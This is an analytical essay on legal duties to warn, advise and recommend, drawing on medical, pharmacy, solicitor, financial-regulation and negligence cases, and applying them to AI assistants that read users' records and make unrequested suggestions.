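Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small and believed most women would ask for a caesarean if told. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but did not ask "specifically about exact risks". The obstetrician said she would have explained them if Montgomery had. The baby's shoulder got stuck, he did not get enough oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

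In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the Scottish courts rejected the patient's claim, partly because she had expressed general worries but had not asked about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, as the Law Gazette reports. In the main judgment, Kerr and Reed (2015) held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

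Their reasons for refusing to make the duty depend on a question apply well beyond medicine. Patients who know more can ask more easily, so a duty triggered only by a question helps the people who need it least. Such a duty also forces courts to draw overly fine distinctions between asking and worrying aloud, and it ignores how intimidating patients find doctors. An assistant may be less intimidating than a doctor, but people who know little will find it just as hard to know what to ask.

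The duty in Montgomery arose because the doctor was recommending a treatment. The judgment doesn't require doctors to raise every subject that might interest a patient. By the same reasoning, an assistant should disclose the risks of whatever it recommends, whether or not the user asked for the recommendation. In the savings pair, both the notification and the reply should therefore mention that share prices may be down when the boiler breaks.

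### What the pharmacist could see

Pharmacists are a closer comparison for an assistant that reads records, because someone else has usually chosen the treatment. In January 1979 a doctor prescribed suppositories for Patricia Riff's migraine, with instructions to use one every four hours. He set no maximum, although standard reference books allowed only two per attack and five a week. During a later attack she used 15 to 17 in about four days, and the drug permanently damaged the circulation and nerves in her foot.

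In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy*, the pharmacy argued that its job was to supply the drug. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court, Kelly (1986) answered that a pharmacist is not a shipping clerk, and that everyone in a health care team must be "to a limited extent, his brother's keeper". The pharmacy should have warned Riff or contacted the doctor, because any competent pharmacist could see the dangerous omission on the prescription itself. The doctor's mistake did not excuse the pharmacy's. Kelly wanted the two professions' responsibilities to overlap so that one could catch the other's errors.

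In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a prescribed drug was dangerous because of the customer's allergies. Heidi Happel had collected prescriptions from a Wal-Mart pharmacy about six times, and each time the staff asked, she told them she was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Her doctor then prescribed Toradol, not realising that people allergic to aspirin must not take it. The pharmacist on duty knew this about the drug, and Happel's allergies were in the computer. Nobody warned her, and she went into anaphylactic shock soon after the first dose.

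The Illinois Supreme Court considered how foreseeable and likely the injury was, the burden of giving a warning, and the consequences of imposing that burden. A warning would have required one telephone call. The court held that a pharmacy must warn the patient or the doctor when it has information about the patient's allergies and knows that the prescribed drug is unsafe for someone with those allergies. It sent the case back for trial on whether Wal-Mart had broken this duty.

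The judges called the duty narrow, and Illinois courts have kept it narrow. *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*, in the National Law Review, describes a later appeal in which the court held that a pharmacy did not have to warn about a drug taken for too long, because Illinois pharmacies have no duty to judge whether a prescription is excessive. Riff might well have lost in Illinois, where courts distinguish between passing on a known fact, which takes no medical judgement, and second-guessing a doctor's choice of dose.

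### The edge of the job

In English cases about solicitors, courts have considered how far a professional must look beyond the task the client set. The French bank Crédit Lyonnais wanted to leave its premises in Kent early. Its lease allowed this if the bank gave six months' notice and paid £11,500 by a fixed date in August 1994. Its solicitors, who charged £500, served the notice on time but did not tell the bank that it would lose the right to leave if it paid late. The bank waited for an invoice, the landlord let the date pass, and the bank had to pay to get out of the lease.

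In *Credit Lyonnais SA v Russell Jones & Walker*, a bank's solicitors said they had done exactly what the bank had asked. Laddie (2002) agreed that a solicitor need not spend time on matters outside the agreed job. But a solicitor who notices a risk while doing that job, or ought to notice it, must tell a client who may be unaware of it, just as a dentist who is treating one tooth and sees that the next one needs attention has to mention it. Laddie did not regard the warning as extra work, because the solicitor is only reporting what the work turned up. He found the solicitors liable. Estates Gazette's *On or beyond the fringe of the retainer?* advises caution about the case, because the bank's letter of instruction plainly showed that the bank had misunderstood a time limit.

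A 2018 Court of Appeal case shows the limits of a solicitor's duty to warn. After a serious motorcycle accident, Cathal Lyons hired solicitors to pursue a claim under an accident policy. He later said they should have warned him about his rights under a separate disability policy. According to Maitland Chambers' *Cathal Anthony Lyons v Fox Williams LLP*, the court held that the solicitors had no duty to do this, or even to tell him to take advice about it. Whitehouse explains in *Professional negligence* that the duty covers only risks that come to a solicitor's attention while carrying out the client's instructions.

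### When an assistant has read the records

Relevant knowledge and an undertaken role mattered in these cases, and both are also present when an assistant reads someone's mail and health records. The assistant may hold facts as specific as Happel's allergies, and its maker has offered to look after part of the user's life. OpenAI's promise that dots will find ways to help "before you ask" seems much broader than an instruction to serve one notice on a landlord. A company that sells its assistant as something that notices problems will find it hard to argue that each task was narrow.

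Laddie left open what happens if a lawyer reads documents that the client never asked the lawyer to read and finds a risk in them. The question matters here because assistants that research in the background do this all the time, though few solicitors do. The main reason for limiting a solicitor's duty is that clients should not get work they haven't paid for. That is a good reason not to make the company search every account for dangers, but it does little to justify silence about a danger the software has already found, since the work is done.

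What an assistant "knows" is less clear. A user's mailbox might hold 40,000 messages, of which the software opened 30 for a task. Those 30 might include two drug names that the model never connected. Under Mosk's approach, or the one in Happel, the company would probably owe a warning only if the system had made the connection. Tobriner and Laddie would also ask whether it should have. For software, the broader test seems right within the material that a task made the assistant read, because the company decides how well the system checks it. Extending the test to the other 39,970 messages would amount to a duty to search them.

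### False reports and the incentive not to know

The strongest objections to a broad duty apply to warning other people about a user. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a young woman in British Columbia and decided not to tell the police about her conversations. In February 2026, she killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge. Lior thinks Tarasoff could support a duty to act in such cases, but points out that moderators are not clinicians, users often don't name a victim, and companies handle millions of accounts.

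An invented example shows why the number of accounts matters. Suppose that 1,000 of an assistant's 100 million users are planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one report in 100 would be right. Tobriner accepted the risk of unnecessary warnings from one therapist who had come to believe a threat after meeting the patient. Police visits to 100,000 harmless people would do much more harm. To limit such mistakes, Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* proposes a narrow duty that would begin only after the system had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the case.

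Privacy also weighs against reports to others. Lior argues that weak confidentiality rules make it easier to impose a duty on AI companies than on therapists. This supports the view that such reports may be lawful, but users without legal protection can still have good reasons to want their conversations kept private. Warning users about their own medicine raises much less of a privacy problem. No employee has to read the messages first, and the assistant reveals nothing to others as long as it keeps the drug's name off a locked phone screen that a colleague might see.

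A duty to warn that depends on what a company knows also gives it a reason to know less. Wal-Mart argued in Happel that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies if the answers could make them liable, and that customers would then lose useful warnings. The Illinois Supreme Court replied that customers who answer such questions rely on the pharmacy to use the answers. If the pharmacy keeps asking but need not warn them, they are worse off than they realise. This reply is persuasive about pharmacies that ask, but it does not show that pharmacies will keep asking. The court judged the risk that they would stop to be worth taking.

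AI companies have the same incentive. Lior worries that they might cut back on monitoring to avoid learning things that would create a duty, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Some ignorance is welcome, because an assistant that never opens a user's health records protects the user's privacy. Ignorance is much harder to defend when the assistant uses those records to suggest recipes and supplements but its maker has switched off any check for dangerous drugs. Under the reasoning in Happel, a company that uses health information to make suggestions should also have to use it to give warnings.

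### A dangerous combination among the receipts

Suppose the user in the medicine pair asks the assistant only to add up a year of pharmacy receipts for an insurance claim. One receipt shows that a second doctor has prescribed another drug. According to standard references, nobody should take the two drugs together because the combination can be fatal.

The company should have a duty to make the assistant warn the user. Reading the receipts was part of the assistant's job, so this case is like that of the dentist and the adjacent tooth. The danger is grave, the references are clear, and a warning takes no more effort than the pharmacist's telephone call. If the user had asked whether the two drugs were safe together, the assistant would have had to mention the danger. After Montgomery, it is difficult to see why a user who knows too little to ask should be told less.

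But the assistant is less certain than Wal-Mart was. The second drug may be for the user's husband, the user may have stopped taking the first, or the doctors may have discussed the combination. These doubts affect what the message should say more than whether to send it. The assistant can say that both drugs appear on the receipts and that references warn against combining them, and advise the user to call a pharmacist before taking the next dose. It should not tell the user to stop either drug, because it doesn't know enough to advise that safely.

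A milder interaction would create a weaker duty, since doctors often handle these by adjusting the dose and may have accepted the risk deliberately. Kerr and Reed also accept that doctors need not discuss risks with patients who make clear they would rather not hear about them. Similarly, a user might have told the assistant never to comment on health. But a general setting chosen months earlier is poor evidence that someone would not want to hear about a combination that could kill them, so the company would do well to ask about such emergencies when the user chooses the setting.

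### If only speaking can lead to blame

Suppose courts or regulators held companies strictly liable for unrequested suggestions but imposed no duty to make them. Imagine that 5,000 of an assistant's million users take a dangerous combination of drugs. The assistant can warn 4,500 of them, but it will also mistakenly warn about 10,000 other users. The warnings would save 450 people from serious harm, but 20 of those warned by mistake would stop taking a drug they needed and end up in hospital.

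A company that sends the warnings may have to compensate those 20 people. If it sends none, 450 people are harmed and it owes them nothing, so switching the warnings off is cheapest. The heavier the duty on suggestions, the more the company saves this way. The injured users would probably never find out that the assistant had the information. Under a duty to volunteer information, the company could also be liable for harm to the 450, and its best course is to keep the warnings and make fewer mistakes.

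This duty can be much narrower than a general duty to be helpful. The claimants who succeeded, or their relatives, had faced physical danger or the loss of an existing right. Laddie quotes an earlier decision that solicitors need not offer a competent client "unsought advice on the wisdom of the transaction". A company should therefore be free to keep quiet about share funds and cheaper internet providers, since a user who misses a good deal is no worse off. It would be different if the user told the assistant to move the $10,000 reserve into the fund and the assistant found an unread redundancy notice while checking the mail for the account details. The assistant should then mention the notice before it moves the money.

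## What do advice and sales rules demand of whoever makes the first move?

When a bank or broker chooses to mention share funds that it has no duty to mention, detailed rules govern what it must check first. Other rules protect people who buy from a seller at the door, and regulators have a policy on software that advises doctors. Under most of these rules, who makes the first move matters less than one might expect. A firm's duties usually depend on how closely its message fits the customer and how strongly it encourages them to act. Who moves first matters mainly when a customer places an order without advice or when a seller catches someone by surprise.

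### Calls to action

The main American rule for brokers is Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019. A broker that recommends a security or an investment strategy to a member of the public must act in that customer's best interest, so the duty depends on what counts as a recommendation. The SEC declined to define the word because it thought a definition might cover too much or too little. It asks whether a reasonable person could see the communication as a "call to action", and whether it would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

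Neither test mentions who started the conversation. The SEC took both from older guidance for brokers, including *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which NASD Regulation, the industry's own regulator, issued when online broking was new. Some of its examples nearly describe the assistants of 2026. A broker makes a recommendation if its software analyses a customer's financial or online activity, with or without the customer's knowledge, and then "pushes" a suggestion to buy or sell a particular security. It also makes one if its website asks for the customer's investment goal, age, finances and tolerance for risk, and then displays a list of securities to buy. The broker owes both customers the same duty, even though only the one who filled in the form wanted suggestions.

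Other examples fall outside the definition. A broker can offer a library of research reports, or a search tool that customers direct themselves, as long as the tool doesn't favour securities that the broker wants to sell. It can also send alerts that customers have requested, such as a notice that a share has reached a certain price. Sending a research report at a customer's request may not count as a recommendation, but sending the same report with a note urging the customer to act on it may.

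NASD Regulation said that sending unrequested information is not necessarily a recommendation. But a broker that sends a particular customer such information about a security should carefully review the circumstances, content, source and manner of delivery to check whether it is making one. It should do this whether an employee or a computer program decided to send the message. If the message reasonably looks like a recommendation, adding a disclaimer doesn't change that.

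### What a broker owes its customers

A broker that makes a recommendation must exercise reasonable diligence, care and skill, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest and does not put the broker's interest first. The SEC judges this by the facts at the time, so a later 30% fall in share prices would not by itself show that the broker broke the rule. The broker must also disclose important facts about its service and deal with its conflicts of interest. It may still earn a commission, and it need not always recommend the cheapest product, but it must reduce the effect of any incentive to put itself first and, in some cases, remove the incentive.

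Regulation Best Interest does not apply to an unsolicited order, such as when a customer decides alone to buy a fund and tells the broker to buy it. This is true even if the broker has recommended something else, and the broker need not refuse an order that goes against its advice. The exemption makes sense because the broker did not influence the decision. It does not cover a customer who asks the broker what to buy, since the answer is a recommendation.

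Brokers generally have no duty to monitor an account after making a recommendation. But if a broker agrees to monitor it, the SEC treats each agreed review as an implicit recommendation to hold whenever the broker suggests no change. A spoken promise is enough to create an agreement, and the SEC will also consider the firm's conduct and its customers' reasonable expectations. A broker that advertised an assistant as checking investments every Monday would probably have made such an agreement, so it would owe the customer care even on Mondays when the assistant sent nothing. A broker that reviews an account without an agreement has no such duty if it then says nothing, but any explicit recommendation that results must meet the usual standard.

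### Personal recommendations in the EU

*Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), the EU's main law on investment services, known as MiFID II, is more explicit. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument, whether the client requested it or the firm initiated it. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on the client's circumstances. European legislators therefore considered who makes the first move and decided that it does not affect whether a firm is giving advice.

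Before recommending a particular product, a firm that gives investment advice must carry out a suitability test. It has to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including how much risk they are willing to take).

Many firms don't give advice and just let clients buy and sell through an app. The *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes a lighter appropriateness test for these firms. The firm checks only whether the client knows enough about this type of product to understand its risks, not whether the client can afford to lose the money. If the client doesn't know enough, the firm has to warn them, but the client may still go ahead.

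Firms can skip even this test for some purchases, under an exemption called execution-only. The part of the directive titled *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms* sets four conditions. The product must be simple, such as a listed share or an ordinary retail fund. The firm must tell the client clearly that it will not assess the product and that the client loses the protection of that assessment. It must also follow the rules on conflicts of interest. Finally, the firm must provide the service at the client's initiative.

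Here the first move does make a legal difference. Under the directive's preamble, clients are not acting on their own initiative if they respond to a personalised message that invites them to make a specific investment or is meant to influence them towards it. Clients who respond to an advertisement aimed at the general public can still be acting on their own initiative, although the firm spoke first there too. So even a rule that explicitly refers to initiative depends partly on whether the message was tailored to the client and pushed them to act.

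### The savings pair under both sets of rules

These rules apply to the savings pair only if we change two details. A broker has to provide the assistant, because Regulation Best Interest would not bind a software company that merely talks about investments. The message also has to name a fund, because NASD Regulation did not count a suggested mix of general asset classes, such as 60% shares and 20% bonds, as a recommendation. It warned, however, that a series of messages could amount to a recommendation even if each was innocent on its own, so a broker probably could not avoid the rules by mentioning low interest on Monday and sending a list of funds on Tuesday.

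Under the American rules, the broker first has to decide whether it is making a recommendation. In the unasked version, the assistant picks out this user because of their $10,000 balance and encourages them to buy the fund. It uses the same balance to encourage the same purchase when asked, so both messages are tailored calls to action and count as recommendations. In either case, the broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that the fund is in the user's best interest, which will be very hard to show because the money is the user's emergency reserve. If the broker earns $50 from the purchase, it must also disclose and manage that conflict, whether or not the user asked.

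The EU rules lead to the same result through slightly different reasoning. Both messages recommend a particular fund based on the user's circumstances, so both count as investment advice and require a suitability test. The firm has to ask whether the user can bear a loss. A user whose only reserve is $10,000 probably cannot, so the firm should not recommend the fund to them.

Who makes the first move matters only when the firm is not giving advice. Suppose the assistant notices the idle balance and sends a notification that a particular fund is charging no entry fee until Friday, with a button to buy it, but without claiming that the fund suits the user. A regulator might well treat this as advice anyway, because the firm chose the recipient by looking at their savings. If it is not advice, the EU firm still cannot treat the purchase as execution-only, because a personalised invitation prompted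 it. The firm must therefore test whether the user understands share funds, which it would not have to do if the user had found and ordered the same fund on their own.

| What happens | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the fund with no prompting | Regulation Best Interest does not apply | The firm may skip the tests if it gives the required warning |
| The user asks about savings and the assistant recommends the fund | The broker must act in the user's best interest | The firm must test suitability |
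| The assistant recommends the fund unasked | The broker must act in the user's best interest | The firm must test suitability |
| The assistant sends a personalised offer, unasked, without advising | The broker must consider whether the offer is a recommendation | The firm must at least test the user's knowledge and experience |

When a firm makes the first move, EU rules therefore add one safeguard, the appropriateness test, but it would not prevent the loss in the savings pair. An experienced investor may understand that share prices can fall, pass the test and still have no money for a boiler. The suitability test would reveal that problem, and firms must apply it whenever they give personal advice, whether or not the user asked.

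### Ready-made suggestions in Britain

The UK has recently made it easier for financial firms to offer suggestions unasked. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), estimates that around 23 million consumers do not get enough help from the existing markets for advice and guidance. In response, the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) sets out targeted support, in which a firm sorts consumers into groups with common characteristics and designs a suggestion for each group. For example, a firm might suggest investing to people who have no expensive debts and hold much more cash than they would need in an emergency.

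Firms can offer targeted support without fully assessing each individual. The FCA's *Millions of people set to get extra help with investments and pensions* says they must still make sure the recommendation is suitable, and should offer it only when it puts consumers in a better position. The FCA made the final rules in February 2026, and the regime began on 6 April. Nineteen firms had permission to offer targeted support by 2 December, according to Wraight's *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (2026). They include Plum, a savings app, which Professional Adviser's *Plum approved for targeted support as it eyes advice market* (2026) expects to be among the first to deliver this support through AI.

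Targeted support counts against the view that unrequested suggestions always need more checking than answers. The FCA has reduced the checking that a firm must do, partly so that firms can reach people who would never ask for advice. OpenAI makes a similar argument for Pulse, that people often don't know what to ask. But a suggestion for a group is also less personal than individual advice, so the FCA has not simply relaxed the standard. A customer who is told that "people in your position often consider investing" has less reason to think that someone has studied their finances.

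An AI assistant could make this distinction hard to maintain. A firm that knows only a customer's age and cash balance can reasonably rely on a well-designed group. But an assistant with access to the user's mail may have read a redundancy notice that makes the suggestion plainly wrong for this user. If the firm sent it anyway, the fact that it suits most of the group would be a weak defence. The firm would be using detailed personal information to decide when to speak, but ignoring it when deciding whether the advice was good.

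Wraight describes a second British reform, which from 2 June 2027 will make it easier for firms to give a personal recommendation on one matter, such as how to invest some savings, without reviewing a person's whole financial life. Firms will have to consider the information relevant to that advice, which in the savings pair would surely include the purpose of the $10,000. A narrow subject does not excuse the firm from asking about that purpose, and a firm that chose the subject itself has little reason to object to the work of asking.

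British law also restricts the electronic marketing messages that companies can send to people who have not agreed to receive them. The restriction applies regardless of the quality of the advice, because its purpose is to prevent unwanted intrusion. According to CMS's *Targeted support*, many firms told the FCA that these rules stood in the way of proactive targeted support, especially for workplace pensions. The government has said it will legislate so that workplace pension providers can send such messages to members who have not opted out of direct marketing.

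### Why doorstep sales come with time to cancel

Consumer law is more concerned with surprise. Unlike most shoppers, someone who answers the door to a vacuum cleaner seller has not thought about whether they want one or compared models, and may sign a contract partly to get the seller to leave. A right to cancel gives the buyer the time to think that they lacked before signing. It also discourages high-pressure selling, since the seller gains little from a contract that the buyer soon cancels.

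Under the US Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule, people who buy from a seller at home generally have three business days to cancel. The rule can apply even if the customer invited the seller. It exempts repairs and maintenance that the customer asked someone to come and do, but if the visitor also sells them something else, they can normally cancel that additional purchase. An assistant that answers a question and adds an unrequested recommendation is in much the same position as a plumber who comes to mend a tap and also sells the customer a water softener, which the original request did not cover.

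The EU gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make away from a trader's premises. The law's stated reason is that these consumers may face psychological pressure or surprise, whether or not they asked the trader to visit. EU countries may extend the period to 30 days for contracts made during unsolicited visits to a consumer's home. The longer period allowed for unsolicited visits is some of the clearest support in existing law for treating an unrequested approach more strictly.

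A phone notification puts less pressure on the user than a salesperson in the home, because the user can ignore it without being rude. But it can be just as surprising, and the same message may contain the purchase button. OpenAI and Meta require their assistants to get approval before buying anything, which gives the user a chance to refuse. A cancellation right would also protect a user who approved too quickly.

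How useful a right to cancel is depends on what the assistant suggested. A person can return a vacuum cleaner or leave a new internet provider fairly easily. Cancellation is harder to allow for share funds, because buyers could wait to see whether prices fell and cancel if they did, leaving the firm with the loss. The American and European cancellation rights generally exclude such investments. In the medicine pair, there is no purchase to cancel, and a user who became ill after stopping a drug cannot undo the illness by withdrawing consent. Suggestions like these need careful checking before the assistant sends them.

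### Informing a doctor and directing one

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and has had to decide when software that makes medical recommendations counts as one. In 2016, Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition. To be excluded, the software must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and must not analyse scans or continuous signals from the body. It must also support a professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

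The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version, 29 January 2026) separates software that informs a professional's judgement from software that replaces or directs it. For a patient with an irregular heartbeat, a program can give the doctor a prioritised list of treatments, and the doctor can choose from it after considering other facts about the patient. A program that issues a specific instruction leaves less room for this judgement, so the FDA generally regards it as a medical device.

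The FDA has softened this approach for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if the software meets all the other conditions. For example, a program may propose a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and previous treatment. This seems sensible, because inventing a second option just to make a list would not help the doctor think.

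Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble may escape FDA regulation as a device, but software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours does not. The FDA reasons that a doctor who has to act immediately is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the recommendation. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* connects this reasoning with the agency's concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends.

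The distinction between informing a doctor and directing one does not depend on whether the doctor asked. The FDA's examples of software that supports a professional's decision include warnings about dangerous drug combinations and reminders about preventive care, which commonly appear without a request. Such a warning can inform a doctor if it includes its reasons, and software can still direct a doctor who asked for its answer.

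By contrast, software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease meets the definition of a device, even if it offers several options and explains its reasons. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for some of this software. But the exclusion Congress created depends on a professional being able to check the recommendation, and the user in the medicine pair has no such professional unless the message refers them to one.

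The asked and unasked versions of the medicine pair are again alike, since both recommend that a patient stop a treatment. An unprompted message might still be useful evidence, though not proof, of what the company intended, which matters because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. If a user asks a general-purpose assistant about tablets, its maker can say that it never meant the product for medical advice. That is less believable when the assistant brings up the tablets itself, because the company must have built or trained it to look for things worth mentioning and allowed health to be among them.

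### What the first move adds

Across these rules, duties arise most clearly when a message is tailored to a person or urges them to act. Both features should create duties, because advice that appears to fit a person's circumstances gives them a reason to stop investigating, and pressure to act may keep them from investigating at all. Someone who asks for advice is as exposed to both effects as someone who receives it unprompted.

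A commission doesn't by itself turn a neutral list of funds into personal advice, but it gives the firm a reason to slant what it shows. The EU therefore applies its conflict rules even to execution-only orders, where the client made the first move and the firm gives no advice. NASD Regulation had a similar concern about search tools. Even if the customer directed the search, a broker lost the exemption for neutral tools if it programmed the tool to favour its own securities.

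Surprise comes closest to making initiative matter in its own right, but either can occur without the other. A homeowner who invited a seller may still feel trapped, as EU law recognises, and a user who told an assistant to look for investments may expect a suggestion. Legislators still use initiative as a test in some places because a court can establish who arranged a visit much more easily than how surprised the customer was.

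Proving who made the first move may be even easier with AI assistants, because the company will usually have a record of every message. Standing instructions complicate the question, because a company might argue that a user who once told the assistant to find better returns took the initiative for every fund it later promotes. That argument should fail under the explanation in MiFID II's preamble if the user bought a particular fund in response to a personalised invitation to buy it.

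The execution-only exemption does not support lighter duties when a user asks a question. An order is good evidence that the customer had already decided, so the firm's influence was probably small. But a question often shows that the user is still undecided and wants advice. For this reason, European and American financial regulators treat the reply as seriously as an unrequested recommendation, and the maker of an assistant would have little basis in their rules for checking replies less.

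These rules differ most between companies that hold a licence and those that do not. A broker has to assess the user before recommending a fund, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant may be able to send the same message without any of the broker's duties. In July 2026, a review for the FCA led by Sheldon Mills identified this problem in the UK. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review found the regulatory boundary broadly sound but under pressure where general-purpose AI outside it shapes consumers' decisions. It did not recommend moving the boundary immediately, and called for a short study of these systems within three to six months. Until regulators settle the matter, users may have more protection when a bank's app suggests a fund than when a general-purpose assistant does, even if the assistant has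 read all their mail.

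## What does negligence law hold an adviser responsible for?

A broker's licence brings special duties, but negligence law also applies to those without a licence. If an unlicensed assistant's advice costs a user $3,000, the user can still try to sue its maker for negligence. To win, the user must persuade a court that the company owed a duty of care over financial loss caused by what its assistant said, and that the duty covered this particular loss. Judges developed most of the relevant rules in cases about bankers, valuers and accountants, who had usually spoken because a client asked them to.

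### Careless words and lost money

The modern law of negligent misstatement began with a case described in isurv's *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*. An advertising agency had booked advertisements for a client and would have to pay for them if the client did not. The agency asked its bank to look into the client's finances, and that bank asked the client's bank, Heller. Heller gave favourable references "without responsibility". The agency relied on them, lost a substantial sum and sued Heller, although the two had no contract.

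In 1963 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that an honest but careless statement can make the speaker liable for financial loss even without a contract. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers, a Sydney firm, the duty arises when someone seeks information from an adviser with a special skill and trusts the adviser to take care, and the adviser knows or ought to know this. Lawyers call this assuming responsibility. An adviser can do so without promising to pay for mistakes, by taking on a task knowing that the other person will reasonably rely on the result. The advertising agency that brought the 1963 case lost because the bank, Heller, had disclaimed responsibility in the references it gave.

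Judges are more cautious about allowing claims for purely financial loss than for injury or damaged property. In one English case, workmen carelessly cut off a factory's power. The owner could claim for the property this damaged, but not for the separate loss of business during the outage. In another, *Caparo Industries v Dickman*, investors who had relied on a company's audited accounts to buy its shares could not sue the auditors, because the audit was meant to help the company and its shareholders run the business. Otherwise, a single careless audit could make the auditors liable to every investor who relied on the accounts.

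This worry applies only partly to an assistant. A mistake in how it judges savings could reach a million people in a day, but the company's software selects each recipient and has access to what each message recommends. The recipients therefore differ from strangers who happen to read a document written for someone else. The caution matters even less in the medicine pair, since a user who falls ill after stopping a drug has a physical injury.

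### The valuer and the mountaineer

Even an adviser who owes a duty may not have to pay for every loss that follows from bad advice. In 1990 a firm of valuers told Nykredit, a mortgage bank, that a disused factory was worth £3.5 million. According to Estates Gazette's *Nykredit Mortgage Bank plc v Edward Erdman Group Ltd*, the bank lent £2.45 million with the factory as security. The borrower defaulted, the property market fell, and in 1993 the factory sold for only £345,000.

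The factory was worth only £2.1 million when the bank made the loan. Estates Gazette's *Nykredit Mortgage Bank plc v Edward Erdman Group Ltd (No 2)* puts the bank's loss at more than £3 million, including unpaid interest. The Court of Appeal made the valuers bear the whole loss because the bank would not have lent anything if it had known the true value. The House of Lords cut the damages to £1.4 million, the difference between the valuation and the true value. The bank would have lost the remaining amount, more than £1.6 million, even if the factory had been worth what the valuers said.

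Lord Hoffmann explained why in *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), usually called SAAMCO, in which the House of Lords decided Nykredit's case and two others. He said a court should first ask what kind of loss the adviser had a duty to prevent, and only then calculate damages. The valuers had estimated the property's market price on one day. The bank decided for itself whether the borrower was reliable, whether the interest was attractive and how large a fall in the market it could afford.

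His best-known example, which *Limits of Damages for Negligent Valuations* quotes, is about a mountaineer who asks a doctor to check his knee before a difficult climb. The doctor examines it carelessly and declares it fit. The mountaineer goes on the climb, which he would have cancelled if he had known the truth, and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been sound.

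Lord Hoffmann distinguished giving someone information for a decision from advising them what to do. Someone who carelessly gives wrong information is liable only for the consequences of its being wrong. Someone who advises on a course of action must consider all its potential consequences and, if careless, is liable for all the foreseeable loss that results from taking it.

The labels "advice" and "information" caused trouble because professionals give most information as a form of advice. In 2017 Lord Sumption instead described a spectrum from advisers who guide the whole decision to those who contribute a small part of the material. He added that an adviser who supplies one fact does not become responsible for the decision merely because that fact was critical to it. Penningtons' *Line of duty* reports that he placed advice on whether to buy a particular stock in the "advice" category.

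### What the advice was for

In 2021 seven justices of the UK Supreme Court decided two appeals, to be read together, on how far professional advisers are liable. One appeal, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, concerned a small lender that had made fixed-rate loans to homeowners over 50. The society borrowed the money at variable rates and protected itself with long contracts called interest rate swaps, whose market value changed constantly. If it reported those changes in full in its accounts, its regulator would require it to hold more capital than it could afford.

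In 2006 the society's accountants, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised that a method called hedge accounting would let it offset most of these changes in its accounts. Interest rates fell after the financial crisis, and when Grant Thornton admitted the mistake in 2013, the society turned out to be badly short of capital. The society paid about £32.7 million to end the swaps early.

The Court of Appeal had classified the advice as information and dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court allowed the society's appeal. In the majority judgment, Lord Hodge and Lord Sales wrote that a court should identify the purpose of the advice, judged objectively, and the risk the duty was "supposed to guard against", then ask whether the loss came from that risk. The society had asked about hedge accounting to find out whether it could afford the swaps under its regulator's rules. It lost money because it could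 not afford them, so Grant Thornton was liable. If a bank on the other side of a swap had gone bankrupt, Grant Thornton would not have had to pay for the resulting loss.

Courts now use Lord Hoffmann's question, whether the loss would have happened even if the information had been right, only as a cross-check. The majority thought it invited lawyers to argue over elaborate hypothetical scenarios, as both sides had done in this case. The court also halved the society's damages because the society was partly to blame, having bought 50-year swaps to match loans to people who were mostly unlikely to live that long. New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021) gives the final sum as £13.4 million, about half the loss that remains after subtracting the society's gains on the mortgages.

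The other appeal, *Khan v Meadows*, was a medical case like the mountaineer's. As South Square's *The mountaineer's knee* explains, a woman went to her doctor to learn whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, because she did not want a child with the disease. The doctor ordered tests that could show only whether she had haemophilia herself. She was a carrier, and later had a son with haemophilia and autism. The doctor had to pay the costs of the haemophilia but not of the autism, although the mother would not have continued the pregnancy if she had known about the gene. She had consulted the doctor only about the risk of haemophilia, and the autism was unrelated to it.

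The majority set out six questions for a negligence claim:

1. Can someone sue in negligence for this kind of harm?
2. Against which risks of harm did the defendant have a duty to take care?
3. Did the defendant breach that duty?
4. Did the breach in fact cause the loss?
5. Is the loss closely enough connected with the subject of the duty?
6. Is there another reason to refuse compensation, for example because the loss is too remote, something else was its effective cause, or the claimant could reasonably have avoided it?

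The purpose of the advice governs the second and fifth questions. The justices did not all agree on this framework, and UKSC Blog records Lord Burrows's doubts about it. But they all agreed on the outcome of both appeals, and their different approaches will often give the same result in cases about advice.

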